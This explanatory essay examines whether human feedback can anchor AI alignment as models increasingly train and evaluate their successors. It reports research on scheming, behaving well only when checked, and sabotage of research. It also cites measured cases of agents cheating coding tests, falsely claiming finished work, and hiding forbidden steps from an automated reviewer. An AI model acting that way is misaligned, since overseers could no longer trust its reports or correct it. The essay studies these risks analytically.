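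The best-known evidence comes from *LIMA* (2023). Researchers at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference labels, and people rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it style and format. Constitutional AI is further evidence, because its sixteen short principles could hardly have worked unless the model that judged the answers could already recognise harmful ones fairly well. Earlier human feedback had also shaped that model, however.

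LIMA's thousand training examples made it a good conversationalist but did not make it reliably refuse to help with harm. Only 13 of the examples concerned safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx challenged the broader claim that fine-tuning is superficial. They found that performance on maths, coding and other tasks kept improving as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, and that a handful of examples mostly changed the model's style. Their tests measured ability more than values, so the results weaken the claim but don't settle where values come from.

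*PrivacyAlign*, the study of AI agents that handle private files, comes closer to testing values. People's comments improved even GPT-5.5's judgement of privacy leaks, so in that small test a frontier model still hadn't learned everything people expect.

Critics also point out that a model can know what people value without acting on it. Human text describes fraud and manipulation as well as kindness, so pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of character. Later training can select a bad one, as when Anthropic's model began to sabotage research after it learned to cheat on coding tests. On this view, if a small signal can select good values, developers can use fewer labels, but each label matters more because a small faulty signal may select bad values.

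Twenty comparisons can single out one way of behaving only if the possibilities differ on the questions people label. Suppose one model is honest and another is honest only when it expects someone to check. The two behave identically on answers where they expect a check, so no number of labels on those answers can separate them. A developer would have to test the model where it doesn't expect a check, which can take far more human work than the twenty comparisons. Measuring a 1% failure rate precisely could take the 9,500 or so labels calculated earlier, more than nine times the number of examples in LIMA's training set.

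## Can human judgement still anchor models that train their successors?

Somebody has to design, run and interpret the tests of whether a model stays honest when it doesn't expect to be checked. Models now do a growing part of this work, along with much of the training that comes before it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did that work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the figure, so it is itself a form of AI feedback and depends on how well those models judge who did the work.

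### From doing the work to reviewing it

A successor is a model whose training an earlier model partly designed, ran or graded. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines a plan in which copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan works only if Agent 0 isn't scheming and each step is small enough for the current agent to do the research that step requires.

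Early in the chain, agents write code, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs for misbehaviour. People choose the research questions, judge whether a result would hold outside the experiment, and weigh the evidence. Later, agents propose the research directions, invent the metrics and write more and more of the safety assessment, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews the work it funded.

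The human anchor would then be very different from the one used for InstructGPT, where OpenAI's contractors made tens of thousands of small judgements about individual answers. A reviewer signing off a safety assessment would make one judgement about a long argument that a model wrote, and that judgement would determine whether the next model starts work on its own successor.

### Errors that reviewers miss

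Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden goals could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong. They leave aside the danger that an agent sabotages the research.

The trouble comes from hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of experiments shows about a much more capable model is probably one of them. Checking a proof isn't, and neither is spotting a bus in a photograph, which people do reliably even if they can't explain how. A developer can't safely test a powerful model by letting it act where it could do serious harm, so researchers rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests and readings of the model's internal activations. Someone then has to judge how much the stand-ins reveal.

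Scientists have often made this kind of judgement badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a luminiferous aether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. A developer may not get the chance to correct an overoptimistic safety assessment, because the mistake could come to light through the deployment of a dangerous model.

Combining evidence is also hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest Agent N+1 isn't scheming but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 50%, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they shift the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that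 the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the results carry no information, the chance of scheming is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%. That is about fifty times higher, even though no paper contains a mistake in its own experiments. An experiment that tested the assumption might lower this figure, but ten more papers that relied on it would hardly do so.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' work would be harder to spot. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their papers are more likely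 to be wrong together. Agents can produce far more research than people, which makes the links between papers harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Finally, a safety argument about a system far more capable than people may use concepts that people can't follow.

These are arguments, not measurements. The closest evidence Bowkis and colleagues offer comes from developers' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. People can still catch many such errors easily, and impossible tasks encourage cheating more than ordinary ones do. The figures show that models sometimes produce misleading work when they can't produce good work, but they don't measure how often a careful reviewer would accept it.

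### When approval stops being evidence

The argument changes what an extra human check is worth. By Bayes' rule, each independent approval multiplies the odds that a safety assessment is sound by

$$\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{flawed})}$$

If reviewers approve 90% of sound assessments and 30% of flawed ones, the ratio is 3, and three approvals multiply the odds by 27. Suppose agents then learn to write assessments that reviewers like, until reviewers also approve 90% of the flawed ones. The ratio is now 1, and even a hundred approvals don't change the odds. The ratio could also fall below 1. If sound assessments state their uncertainties and are approved 60% of the time, while flawed ones sound confident and are approved 80% of the time, each approval is mild evidence that the assessment is flawed.

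The formulas for correcting a biased AI judge don't help here because they treat human labels as the truth. If people err in a consistent way, more labels narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer can't solve the problem by training agents directly on human feedback for these tasks. The developer has to improve the judgements, or train agents on easier tasks and find a way to tell whether the skill carries over.

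### Ten checks in a row

When each model trains the next, the checks have to work repeatedly. Suppose every new generation has one serious flaw, and each check misses it 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten generations is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If only one generation in five has a serious flaw, the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%.

Whether later checks catch a missed flaw may matter more. Suppose each model inherits any flaw that nobody caught in its predecessor, perhaps through training data the predecessor generated, and the developer fixes every flaw a check finds. If the checks are independent, the next one has a 95% chance of catching the inherited flaw. The tenth model then has only about a 5% chance of carrying an undetected flaw, and that flaw would nearly always be new in that generation.

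If the checks all miss the same 5% of flaws, the chance of at least one miss in ten generations is still 40%. But no later check corrects a miss, so the chance that the tenth model carries a missed flaw is also 40%. Fresh human input in every generation limits drift in self-consuming training, but it wouldn't help here if the new reviewers missed the same flaws.

Real checks probably fall between these cases. A benchmark reused on each generation misses the same things each time, but a new team with a new method may catch them. The checks also depend on each other because Agent N helps to check Agent N+1. If an undetected flaw in Agent N raised the next check's miss rate from 5% to 50%, two misses in a row would happen 2.5% of the time instead of 0.25%. A developer with a limited budget for checking may therefore gain more by changing the method between generations than by repeating one method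 more often.

### What automated researchers can already do

Agents already do some alignment research well, at least where someone can score the result. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wen and colleagues in which agents optimised metrics that people had devised, such as performance gap recovered, which measures success in weak-to-strong generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually devise the metrics too, and a flaw in one of those would spread to all the research that relied on it.

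*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.

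For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The leading methods that the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Agents that optimised against only one benchmark found methods that didn't carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered a good deal.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field spent up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. If chance gave the scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of 150 equally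 good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They paid their researchers $150 an hour, against about $4 for an agent, so giving people 150 attempts would have been expensive.

In another comparison from the study, thirty runs started from a human idea and thirty from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. People therefore added little on these tasks by suggesting where to start. The project still depended on people to decide what counts as deception and which tests measure it, and agents in both groups had read the same research literature.

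Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to resemble the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents, and the true rate could be higher.

On Anthropic's website, the study has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its introduction credits "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" with deciding what works. The paper's narrower wording is more accurate, because language models grade some of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they don't require the hard-to-supervise judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The agents' success therefore doesn't count against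 that argument, but it does show that a large amount of useful alignment work falls outside it.

Another experiment closely resembles a model training its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the trained model's alignment scores approached those of the released model. The scores cover only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so they don't measure how the model would behave elsewhere.

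### What a few hundred votes can steer

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of a whole training process and had people judge the results. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Ten frontier models each trained a copy of the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for up to six days, choosing their own data and methods. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the resulting assistants' answers without knowing which model had written which. In a second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it.

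After adjusting for answer length and formatting, eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's own assistant. The median gain across all ten was 28 rating points, enough to turn an even match into one the model wins 54% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. If each model had an even chance of gaining or losing ground, at least eight of ten would gain about 5% of the time. All ten gaps also depend on the same rating for NVIDIA's assistant, so an error in that rating would shift them all. And the agents had extra time and computing power in the second stage, so Huang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the votes from that of more training. A group of agents that got the three days but not the votes would have let them separate the two.

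The votes influenced what the agents worked on. Some agents noticed incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals, and changed their training to fix them. Others noticed that people liked long answers, which had won 72% of the decisive votes in the first stage, and one concluded that length was "the only lever". The median answer from the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's human rating rose by 172 points, more than any other's. Its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points. Across the ten models, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores.

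Safety changed independently of the votes. The agents' instructions didn't mention it, and visitors voted for whichever answer they thought was better. The model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained gained 68 points with voters, while its score on a test of help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Three other models became noticeably safer on the same test. A few hundred human judgements may be enough to improve a model on what people were judging, but they don't prevent the rest of its behaviour from changing.

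The experiment also covers at most one generation of a model training its successor. The agents trained a smaller model instead of improving themselves, and none of the models they produced trained another.

### A person at every generation

One proposal is to require human approval before any model replaces its predecessor, so that someone outside the chain can always stop it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, where a customer-service model learns from its own failures. An outside frontier model inspects its conversations, identifies whether the customer-service model or some other component caused each failure, and prepares a correction for training. A new version has to match the old one in simulated cases, perform well enough in a comparison with real customers, and get a person's approval.

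Over five rounds, the failure rate in the inspections fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 points below that of the GPT-5.4 system the new system was meant to replace, and ended 1.7 points above it.

Jiang and colleagues don't test how much the human approval contributed. The approver also has much better evidence than the reviewer of a safety assessment would. The simulation records whether a refund went through, independently of the model's output, and a bad release shows up in customers' ratings before it does lasting harm.

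Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that approval would stay meaningful in harder cases. He compares the reviewer to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, people would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman model's claims about a more capable one.

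A developer could measure how often reviewers approve flawed work. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The results would show whether the reviewers' approval is evidence that work is sound. A rule requiring a measured detection rate would therefore be stronger than one requiring only a signature, though the test covers only mistakes that a person or agent thought to plant.

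### Fewer checks in better places

Chen and colleagues think their results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods on a scale that people can't match, and people refine what the agents find. The human work is small compared with the number of experiments, but it sets the goal of every experiment. Research on preference labels similarly found that human labels on well-chosen pairs improved models more than the same number of labels on random pairs.

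It is hard to know which of the thousands of papers behind a safety assessment people should read closely. A developer might ask an agent to select the few that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then be relying on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

Another proposal, called compactification, would leave people with far less research to check. An agent designs a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A separate agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the studies score higher when its predictions are more accurate. But studies can score well by reproducing conclusions that rest on a false assumption, so reviewers would still have to question the assumptions behind the research.

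RSI Arena raises the related problem that developers can't know which few judgements to collect if they don't know in advance which behaviour will change. Its votes were easy to collect and the agents used them, but nobody had asked voters about harmful requests. Huang and colleagues leave open how much feedback, and of what type, is needed for reliable improvement.

### Proofs and experiments in place of judgement

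Human judgement would matter less if mechanical checks could replace more of it. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely if developers meet three conditions. They must find ways to evaluate the research, including the parts that experiments and formal proofs can't check. They must prevent scheming, or get good work even from models that scheme. And they must allow enough time, data and money. He is most hopeful about research that experiments and proofs can check, and suggests having agents do a huge amount of it, partly to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

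Bowkis and colleagues would reply that experimental results still have to be interpreted. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote for colleagues, explains why this is harder for alignment than for most research. A developer that wants an AI system to make money can first let it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, then let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but the developer can usually survive a failure and try again. The most direct test of alignment, deploying a superintelligent system and seeing what it does, could be catastrophic, and safer tests may not measure what matters.

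The seriousness of this problem depends on how much each model resembles the last. One reader of the note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, researchers should learn a good deal about Agent N+1 from testing Agent N. But small changes can still add up to a model quite unlike the one they developed the tests on.

Another reader suggested splitting a safety argument among specialists, with a leading mathematician vouching for the maths and engineers for the design, but "wouldn't bet the world on it". The mathematician can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone else has to judge whether a real model satisfies them. Debate and similar methods don't yet solve this problem, because their designers assumed that the parts of an argument combine simply, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are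 uncertain and correlated.

Experiments can at least test human judgement where researchers already know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose having non-experts use AI help on tasks that experts can grade. They also propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. These experiments could replace the invented 5% miss rate with a measured one, but only for problems that people can solve.

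### Waiting until people understand the chain

Conitzer would rather not start the chain yet. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because people were picturing different outcomes. Some pictured a more powerful version of today's software, others a system that runs factories and robots by itself, and others one that thinks in terms humans can't grasp.

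Human feedback would be of very little use in that last case. Conitzer compares seeking it to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference about dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help decide where to move.

Conitzer accepts that some help from capable AI is a good idea, but he calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". Building the automated researcher would be the last piece of human alignment work, and everything afterwards would depend on how well people did it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a more gradual plan, in which people hand over primary responsibility only once agents outperform them at every relevant task. But on tasks that are hard to supervise, people would struggle to tell when agents had begun to outperform them.

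The usual objection to waiting is that a competitor will go ahead anyway. Conitzer examines this objection with a game in which two players each decide whether to start. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage *r* to both players. If the damage from two chains adds up, starting changes a player's result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. With *r* = 0.75, each player gains 0.25 by starting, but if both start, each ends up at −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if both waited. With *r* = 1.5, starting always lowers a player's result by 0.5, so even a purely selfish developer should wait.

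The objection is stronger if a second chain adds no danger, perhaps because either all such chains end in disaster or none do. With *r* = 1.5, a player whose rival has already started gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by abstaining. But if neither starts, each gets 0, and a player who starts alone gets −0.5. An agreement to wait would therefore hold without enforcement if both sides believe the risk is that high. A developer that puts *r* at 0.25 would start in either version of the game.

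The game also treats starting as a single decision, like pressing a button. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months without any such decision. Conitzer accepts that the button is a simplification and notes that people could make it a real decision by defining a red line in advance.
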